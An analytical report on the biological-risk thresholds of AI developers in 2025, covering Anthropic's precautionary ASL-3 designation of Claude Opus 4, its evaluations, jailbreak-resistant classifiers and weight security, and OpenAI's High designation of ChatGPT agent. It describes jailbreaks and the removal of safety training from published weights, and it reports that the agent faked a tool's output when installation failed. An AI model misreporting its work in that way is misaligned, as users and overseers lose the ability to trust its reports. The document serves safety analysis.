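# Biological-Risk Thresholds and the Open Release of Frontier AI Models, 2025–2026

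## What the biological-risk thresholds are and what they require

A biological-risk threshold is a level of ability at which an AI company has promised to put stronger safeguards around a model, because the model might help someone make a biological weapon. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each had such a threshold in force. The thresholds cover general-purpose models, which also write software and summarise contracts, so a safeguard adopted because of biological risk controls access to everything else the model can do. These safeguards most affect the decision whether to publish the model.

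### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces by training. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers send requests and receive answers, often through a programming interface (API), but never hold the file. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online, so anyone with the hardware can run it, copy it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

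Most of what a company can do to prevent misuse depends on keeping the model's weights private. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a typical set of measures. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content related to biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems check traffic afterwards for what the classifiers missed. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days to weeks. Vetted institutions with a legitimate need can get exemptions, which Anthropic can revoke. None of these measures work on a copy that someone has downloaded and runs themselves. That copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but whoever has the weights may be able to remove this training, as Google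 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) acknowledges.

The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are published. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company cannot adequately protect a model that needs protections, it withdraws the model and substitutes a less capable one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, rates biological misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models behind an API because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse, and the company could then switch the model off. That argument does not apply to models with published weights, because nobody can switch them off.

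Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the difference as a formula. They multiply the expected harm from a model offered through a public API, E[H], by an exposure factor s that depends on how the developer releases the model, so harm under release condition r is s_r × E[H]. The factor is 1 for the public API and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights because users can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into other tools. The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The values of s in the paper's treatment of cyberattacks are the researchers' own assumptions.

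### The thresholds in force in spring 2025

Each company defines its threshold in terms of uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the AI model than with only their other tools. This definition requires a person, an amount of help and a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the two policies already named specify these as follows, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

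| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 14 May 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 4 February 2025 |
| Person helped | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science or engineering), with funding and up to a year | A "novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Help that counts | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significant help with dual-use scientific protocols that substantially raises the ability to cause mass casualties |
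| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| What it triggers | The ASL-3 standards for deployment and for security | Safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and stronger security | A reviewed safety case before general release, and recommended security at about level SL 2 |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. Its deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security safeguards must prevent criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing the model's weights. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. SL 2 is a level on a security scale drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation.

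Two of the companies also had a higher threshold. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers help to state programmes, which Anthropic describes as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class, state-backed team. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to equipment. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the lower threshold, which this report calls the biological line. A model crosses it if it can meaningfully help people with basic training to make known weapons.

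The three texts look much alike at that lower level. Anterola and colleagues agree, but they describe the convergence as only textual and could not quantify it because the evidence on biological risk was too thin. The texts do not quantify "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantial". The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's High level means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in a survey of developers' safety policies that there was no agreed way to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

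A model could also give a novice substantial uplift without making harm much more likely. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. A language model helps mostly at stages where the obstacle is information. If the stages that require physical materials or practical skill remain very unlikely to succeed, the overall chance stays small even after a large gain elsewhere.

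The thresholds' baselines are all set in the past or in a world without generative AI. Anthropic chose 2023 as its baseline to see how much risk the current generation of models creates as a whole, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. A model can therefore exceed a threshold while adding nothing to what a person could already do with another freely downloadable model. The companies use separate clauses to address marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools others have already made available. Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI allowed itself a similar adjustment, provided it said so publicly, did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its recommended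 security for a model no more capable, in the relevant respects, than others that are already widely available and have not been shown to have contributed to severe risks.

The companies' safeguards restrict the open release of models above the threshold to varying degrees, though no company wrote a rule against it. Anthropic's restriction is the tightest. To deploy a model under ASL-3, the company must show by adversarial testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously useful help from it. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that such tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass once the weights are out. ASL-3 also requires the company to protect the weights from theft, which would make little sense if it then released them.

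OpenAI's policy is more permissive about open release. Releasing a model's weights can call for a new assessment, with tests on a version fine-tuned as an attacker might do it. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a High model is safe to deploy: that users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitoring will catch those who do, or that only trustworthy people have access. An open release rules out the last two. The first still holds if the ability is missing from the weights, for instance because the developer filtered the training data, and if fine-tuning does not restore it. Google DeepMind's policy is the loosest on this point, because it allows the company to relax its recommended security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

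### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. If it cannot show this, the company says it "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must run a full assessment when a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined, or when six months of improvements in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. In the assessment, the company maps the plausible routes to harm, tests a version of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and estimates how far further tuning could raise the results.

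A precautionary designation treats a model as above a threshold because the developer cannot rule that out, without having found that the model is above it. The model gets the same treatment as one known to be dangerous. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025. In a footnote, the company said it expected a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. Ruling out the risk is difficult, according to Anthropic, because the tests are hard to do well and take longer to give a clear result as models approach the level of concern.

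OpenAI had no such written default. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The company is to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold, before any formal finding. Google DeepMind sets an alert level intended to trigger before a model reaches the threshold.

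A precautionary designation is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since it may reflect the state of testing as much as the model itself. It is also easy to reverse. Anthropic said that it might return Claude Opus 4 to the ordinary protections if further work showed that they were sufficient. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a doubt that would lead it to add classifiers and monitoring to a closed model can stop it from releasing an open one.

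### Thresholds for harm, none for advantage

These limits all concern specific kinds of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible and measurable route to such harm, the outcome is one that existing tools could not produce, and the effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company would not cross any of these limits merely by using its model to outcompete every rival.

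The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion, whose Critical level described content that could move almost anyone to act. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing and argued that developers may still need to work on complex social problems. Anthropic also left persuasion out, saying it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

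None of the three texts of spring 2025 contains a threshold for economic or strategic advantage. The closest are the thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic had two. AI R&D-4 is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. AI R&D-5 is a dramatic acceleration of progress, defined as two years of average growth in effective training compute (hardware and better methods together) within one year. Anthropic estimated that this growth averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold is 35² ≈ 1,000-fold. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant. Its Critical level is fully automated research. One sign of this would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's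 two levels are a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, and full automation of the research process at a competitive cost.

Google DeepMind recommended tighter security for models that automate AI research (SL 3 and SL 4) than for a model that helps with biological weapons (SL 2). It reasoned that unrestricted access to a model that automates AI research could let anyone with enough computing hardware quickly build far stronger systems, which is close to a concern about power. Anterola and colleagues likewise observe that automated research has no single route to harm but could worsen other risks, including the concentration of power.

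Still, faster research is not the same as a lead over rivals. If three companies pass AI R&D-5 in the same month, none of them has gained on the others. A model that did most of the world's accounting and legal drafting could make its owner very rich without speeding up AI research. The two concerns also call for different remedies. At the lower research levels, Anthropic and OpenAI require protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic also requires a written case that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explains how the company has reduced those risks to an acceptable level, for instance by monitoring. These measures may well be sensible, but they leave the model under its owner's control, so they would not reassure someone worried about the owner's power. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in 2026; this comparison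 applies to the texts in force when the first designations came.

### Power-relevance, decisive advantage and the claim in three parts

To judge whether biological limits take effect before models become power-relevant, we need to define that term. A model is power-relevant if having it would noticeably change the economic or strategic standing of a company or a state. A decisive economic advantage is a much larger effect, a lead in productive capability so large and lasting that its holder could outcompete rivals or dictate terms to them.

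Four signs help to recognise either condition, and they differ mainly in degree.

- Revenue share. A power-relevant model earns enough to change the order of firms in an industry. With a decisive advantage, one owner would take the larger part of the income across many industries.
- Substitution for skilled labour. Employers give the model work for which they used to pay trained people, and hiring or wages show it. For a decisive advantage this would have to extend to most skilled work, with no comparable substitute on sale elsewhere.
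- Acceleration of the owner's own research. The developer produces better models measurably sooner because it has this one. The advantage becomes decisive if the gains compound faster than rivals can copy them.
- A lead that rivals cannot close. A few months may be enough for power-relevance. A decisive lead has to survive heavy spending and imitation by competitors.

Revenue is the easiest of these signs to observe but also the easiest to misread, because several companies can grow rich at once without any of them gaining on the others. The most important sign of a decisive advantage is a company's lead over its competitors.

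The claim examined here is that limits meant to prevent misuse now determine which general-purpose models the public can have, and that this happened too early for the models' power to have been the reason. The claim has three parts, and any of them could be true without the others.

- Order: frontier models reached the biological line before any other threshold that would restrict their release.
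- Closure: once a model reaches the biological line, its weights stay unpublished.
- Power: the models that the line kept closed were not yet power-relevant.

An earlier crossing of a cyber or AI-research threshold would refute Order. On a stricter reading, good evidence that the designated models gave novices little real help would also refute it, because the developers would then have reached the threshold formally but not in fact. Controlled trials with novices can settle the stricter reading, while the looser one depends only on what the companies announced and when.

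Closure fails for a developer that publishes a model it considers over the threshold. It fails more broadly if someone else publishes an equally capable model, because the public then has the capability regardless of what the first developer decided. Anthropic sold Claude only as a closed model long before any version came near CBRN-3, so its decision not to publish weights afterwards is weak evidence about the threshold's effect. Developers that wanted to publish and held back provide better evidence.

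Evidence of the four signs would refute Power if it concerned the withheld models at the time they were withheld. A later model's success would not refute it. If a withheld model proved relevant to power but fell far short of giving a decisive advantage, Power as stated would be false. That would not refute the weaker proposition that the biological-risk threshold caused general models to be withheld before any of them could have let one owner dictate terms to the rest.

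## May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Opus 4, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline for every earlier Claude model. ASL-2 consists mainly of training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections.

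### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for the company to release it under ASL-2. But it had improved on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as stand-ins for steps towards a biological weapon, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After that launch, according to Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections, the company decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it wanted to start early on the repairs it expected the first version to need.

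Anthropic therefore made part of the decision before it had the evidence. In the system card for the two models (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic presents the precaution as a result of its tests, which let it confidently rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4 but not the need for ASL-3. The two accounts are compatible, because the company's policy requires ASL-3 safeguards unless it can rule out the need for them. But a company that has already built the safeguards has little reason to work hard to show that a model doesn't need them. The date of the designation therefore depended partly on when Anthropic was ready and partly on what Opus 4 could do.

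### What the tests measured

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which have a low bar, and rule-in tests, which have a high one. A model that stays under the rule-out bar is safely below the threshold, while clearing the rule-in bar is positive evidence of the dangerous ability. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests. A model that clears a rule-out bar may still be harmless, but Anthropic can no longer use that test as evidence that it is.

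Nearly all of Anthropic's own testing was biological and focused mainly on pandemics. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results. Where it could, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safety training. The table gives the main results from the system card.

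| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to a control group | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant additional risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long-form virology task 1: best of five attempts | Under 0.50 rules out; over 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology task 2: success within five attempts | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
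| Virology questions with images (VCT) | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level on three |

The planning trial comes closest to measuring uplift, which the threshold is based on. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including its extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

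The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13) and the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11). Dividing by the control score gives the ratios in the table. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out ASL-3. That judgment is sensible with groups this small, since the same Opus 4 score would have produced a ratio of 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

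The upper bar is harder to understand. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' tests by the research organisation Epoch AI soon after the launch, points out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Unless the scale runs past 100%, no model could have reached that ratio. Anthropic also had an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, because 0.25 plus 0.8 is 1.05. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor its reasons for choosing 2.8 and 5, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bars were set correctly.

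The trial also measured only participants' plans for a weapon, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic calls trials of this kind substantially weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Comparing Opus 4 with the internet alone also overstates the risk it added, because Anthropic was already selling Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. That model scored 1.53× when Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the earlier trial. If the two trials are comparable, Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a factor of about 1.65.

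Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days in long conversations with the models, looking for where Claude would help an attacker and where it would fail to. This expert red-teaming had no numerical threshold. The specialists reported on whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, and that Sonnet 4 showed some improvement, but not enough to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

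An exercise like this can show where the model helps, which a single score from a trial cannot. It shows less about who would benefit, because a novice might lose months to a wrong answer that a specialist would recognize and dismiss. A novice might also fail to ask the question that drew out the useful answer.

The long-form virology tasks tested the model without a human partner. Working as an agent, the model used software tools over many steps and had to complete every part of a process that combined design work with laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the bar for ruling ASL-3 in. This is the only result in the table where Opus 4 passed a threshold that Anthropic had set as positive evidence of danger, and Anthropic said only that the results on the two tasks together had raised its level of concern. Sonnet 4 scored between the two bars on both tasks, where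 Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation, so these tasks did not clear it either. The planning trial and the red-teaming provided stronger grounds for clearing Sonnet 4, though its group in the trial had used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model.

Both virology scores are based on the best of five attempts. That is a fair way to find the limit of a model's ability, but an attacker who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one does not benefit from the extra attempts. Anthropic makes the same argument elsewhere in the system card, where it prefers the average to the best of 30 attempts on questions about unusual biological engineering, but it did not apply this reasoning to the virology tasks. Most of the gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the design portion, which a model can do entirely on a computer.

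The question sets did little to separate the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test practical laboratory troubleshooting, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that average, so a high score could not distinguish Opus 4 from a model that Anthropic had judged safe. On the 33 weapons questions, both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors, which had reached expert level on 18. Anthropic had little confidence in this test because human graders scored it inconsistently. In another SecureBio test, which measured whether models could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, no model completed the whole task.

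Anthropic found it easier to rule out ASL-4. On tests of whether it could help state programmes, Opus 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 0.45 on the unusual-engineering questions and the older model scored 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level at which the ability could no longer be ruled out. An outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 thought it unlikely to give specialists substantial help with novel threats.

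### Why the results left the question open

The results suggest that Opus 4 was better than its predecessor at some of the tasks involved in making a weapon, but they do not settle whether this would enable a novice to complete the whole process. Opus 4 stayed below the threshold in the trial with human participants but exceeded it on one task that did not involve them. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, and that experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters. It had funded longer studies of the role of hands-on skill, and laboratory trials followed later.

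Epoch AI, which is independent of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. In its view, the tests made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons but did not provide strong evidence of it, and Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking the precaution. A low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, because a model can do well on questions while the real obstacles are manual technique and assembling a well-equipped laboratory without attracting notice. Tests that covered those obstacles would be slow and expensive, and Epoch AI doubted that developers could run them regularly. As models improve and stop getting low scores, developers lose this evidence of low risk and have nothing equally clear to replace it.

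Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic said it could not rule out dangerous biological capability, but other models may have had that capability earlier. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, while Epoch AI counted four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released the month before. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders did not know how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Epoch AI found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. These gaps matter for the claim that frontier models reached the biological threshold before any other limit.

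In the same system card, Anthropic placed Opus 4 below AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, so its biological threshold did come before its AI research threshold. But Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Opus 4 to cross. The policy then in force listed cyber operations only as a capability under investigation, with no defined level or required safeguards, so even an alarming ability to hack would not have triggered anything automatically.

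### The protections against misuse

Anthropic designed its deployment safeguards to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat both the model's training and the surrounding filters across many questions. The company's advisers thought most of the danger lay in long processes in which an attacker repeatedly asks the model for help, which would require a dependable jailbreak. Anthropic therefore said in its announcement that the new measures did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

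The central measure is the set of real-time classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, the company started with a written "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but related to the threat. It then had a language model generate artificial requests and answers for each group, and trained other language models on these examples to block the harmful ones and let the rest through. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the other CBRN threats.

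Classifiers like these sometimes block legitimate work and add computing to every request, an overhead that Anthropic described as moderate. Biologists whose work falls in the middle group would be affected most, so the company set up exemptions. Organisations that already have a relationship with Anthropic can apply, and the company checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed the usage rules. Approved users are exempt from only some classifier actions, and Anthropic continues to monitor their accounts.

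Anthropic backs up the real-time classifiers with slower, offline monitoring, within limits set by privacy and data retention. This monitoring cannot interrupt a conversation, but it can use more computing per case and so makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic uses it to estimate how often the real-time checks fail and how often they wrongly block users. The company also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. It ran the first round of this bug bounty before the launch, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the new classifiers, and then moved the programme to Opus 4. The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had found remedies. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

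Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations on a newly found jailbreak, then trains a classifier on them to block similar requests. Anthropic's research found that this works well against attacks that closely resemble the original and less well against those that differ more.

### The protections against theft

Someone who stole the weights would avoid all of those checks, as does anyone who downloads published weights, so the second half of ASL-3 covers security. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, most of them standard practice at careful companies, such as allowing only approved software to run on employees' machines and requiring extra review for changes to sensitive code. About 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related areas, within the 5–10% the policy expected.

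Limits on outbound bandwidth are the more unusual control. The weights of a large model are a very big file, so if Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold it, a thief needs a long time to copy it. That gives the security team a chance to notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection. Anthropic called its first version preliminary. It hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed.

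Two-party authorisation controls employees' access to the model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval for that request. The permission expires after a set time. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore does not automatically get the weights.

The standard lists the attackers that these controls should stop: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary insiders, and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new methods of attack, "sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state. Anthropic's policy excludes the state programmes and the non-state groups on the grounds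 that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

That reason makes sense only for a limit on misuse. A government that could steal Opus 4 would not need its help with a known weapon. If Anthropic had been guarding the model for its economic or strategic value, it would have worried first about theft by a rival state. The list does include corporate espionage teams, which gives Anthropic's commercial position some protection, but the standard as a whole fits the view that Anthropic put these controls on Opus 4 because it was concerned about weapons, not power.

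### The changes made before the launch

Critics noticed that Anthropic had changed its commitments twice in the two months before it applied ASL-3 protections. The first change came on 31 March 2025, when it dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic always knew the next limit before passing the current one. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

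Some of the criticism went too far, since Anthropic had not abandoned ASL-4. Its staff replied that the policy did specify the thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that the company had tested Opus 4 for both before release and ruled them out. The narrower complaint is better founded, because the policy specified which abilities would require ASL-4 but not the deployment safeguards, which Anthropic promised to detail in a future update. The original commitment would also have required Anthropic to specify in advance the tests that would warn it of the next level.

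The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and concerned insiders. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined in a footnote to the policy as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Critics suspected that this might include much of the technical staff. They added that criminals commonly break in by hijacking an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own employees may not be secure against criminals either. Because of the timing, some suspected that Anthropic could not have met the older standard, but they had no direct evidence, and outsiders could not check.

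On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". In the changelog, it argues that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights do not affect the risk much.

The argument is partly reasonable, but it depends on only the thief benefiting from a theft. A thief who posted the file online would in effect turn a closed model into an open-weight one, giving many people an unguarded copy. Anthropic's report on the protections says that stolen weights could give attackers the persistent, unfettered access at the centre of its threat model. How much the change weakened security depends on how many employees fell under the new definition, which Anthropic did not disclose. Two-party authorisation also applies to those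 employees, so they were still not free to take the model, even though the standard no longer required protection against them.

### What became of the provisional status

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it left open the possibility of lifting the ASL-3 protections after further evaluation. Instead, by the time it updated the model as Opus 4.1 that August, it was more concerned with how close the model was to ASL-4. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports another round of ASL-3 tests but lists the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first.

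Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and kept the protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists classifiers, access controls and security controls among the measures that carried over. The July 2026 version goes further and makes the ASL-3 protections, first applied because of doubt about Claude Opus 4, a minimum for any model that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic undertakes to "maintain or improve on" the protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones.

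The protections also came to cover more of Anthropic's products. In May 2025, a customer who wanted a new Claude model without the ASL-3 classifiers could use Sonnet 4. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was releasing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5. It treated Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, the company's newer label for the lower threshold.

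## July and August 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability in biology

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI warned that its own upcoming models would reach the High level for biology. It gave that label first to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs software on a user's behalf, and then to the reasoning model in GPT-5. It released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. Both times OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

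### The warning of June 2025

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected forthcoming models to reach the High level and that the company was stepping up its testing. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this level from some successors to o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift", the kind of help its High level describes. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* lists access controls and hardened infrastructure among the measures against this.

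OpenAI told the public to expect a High designation before it had published any results for the models that received it. Outsiders therefore learn less about the test results from the designation, as with Anthropic's early decision about Opus 4.

### What ChatGPT agent added to o3

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, and much of what was new about it was the combination of tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products: deep research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report, and Operator, which controls a web browser. The agent also has a terminal for running code and can connect to services such as Google Drive.

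OpenAI based the designation on accumulated progress. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, it wrote, and increases that look minor one at a time can together take a model across the threshold. Its own question sets do show only a small step:

- Virology troubleshooting. On 350 questions from SecureBio, a version of the agent without safety training and with browsing scored no higher than earlier models. Even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%.
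- Faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset into open-ended ones. In each, the model has to correct a serious error in a common published procedure, given the result of carrying it out. The agent scored highest of the models, but below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs.
- Tacit knowledge. These questions cover things that people normally learn only by working in the field. Every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. In August OpenAI reported that o3 still had the best result.
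- Stages of making a weapon. On long written questions about five stages of the process, both the agent and o3 with browsing scored above 20% at every stage.

Browsing makes such scores harder to interpret. A model that finds the answer online gets credit without solving the problem, which testers call contamination. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. After OpenAI removed more of the contamination, o3's score fell below that median. It makes little difference to a would-be attacker whether the model worked out an answer or found it, but if a web search would turn up the answer, the model adds less to what the attacker could do alone.

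The outside tests showed more clearly where tools helped. Eight people at SecureBio tried the agent without its safety training and found it better than o3 on tasks that required gathering and comparing sources, and about as capable on other tasks. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favored the agent. The result is fair evidence that tools let the agent answer some additional questions, but it does not measure an overall gain.

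Two virologists at SecureBio then spent about ten hours questioning the agent. Its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. The virologists could also ask for background, experimental design and practical help in a single request. SecureBio thought these abilities would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent was less dependable at operating specialist software. When it failed to install one biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. OpenAI's o3 had done the same after similar failures.

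OpenAI also commissioned experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, to test whether the model could help design new biological threats. The experts rated none of the exchanges as Critical. The model could summarise published work, but they found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous. This is the clearest negative finding in the card, and it concerns the higher threshold, Critical.

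### Who would benefit

Seven other specialists used the agent for three to five hours each and gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They rated it close to a subject expert on questions that required only knowledge. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and the agent gave some wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's time and thousands of dollars. The specialists thought the main danger was a resourceful and persistent novice.

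The High threshold concerns novices, but the specialists thought people with more training would gain most. OpenAI partly addressed this mismatch by adding a second scenario to its threat model, in which the model helps experts create, modify and use known agents. Its safeguards also covered that scenario, although the definition of High did not require it.

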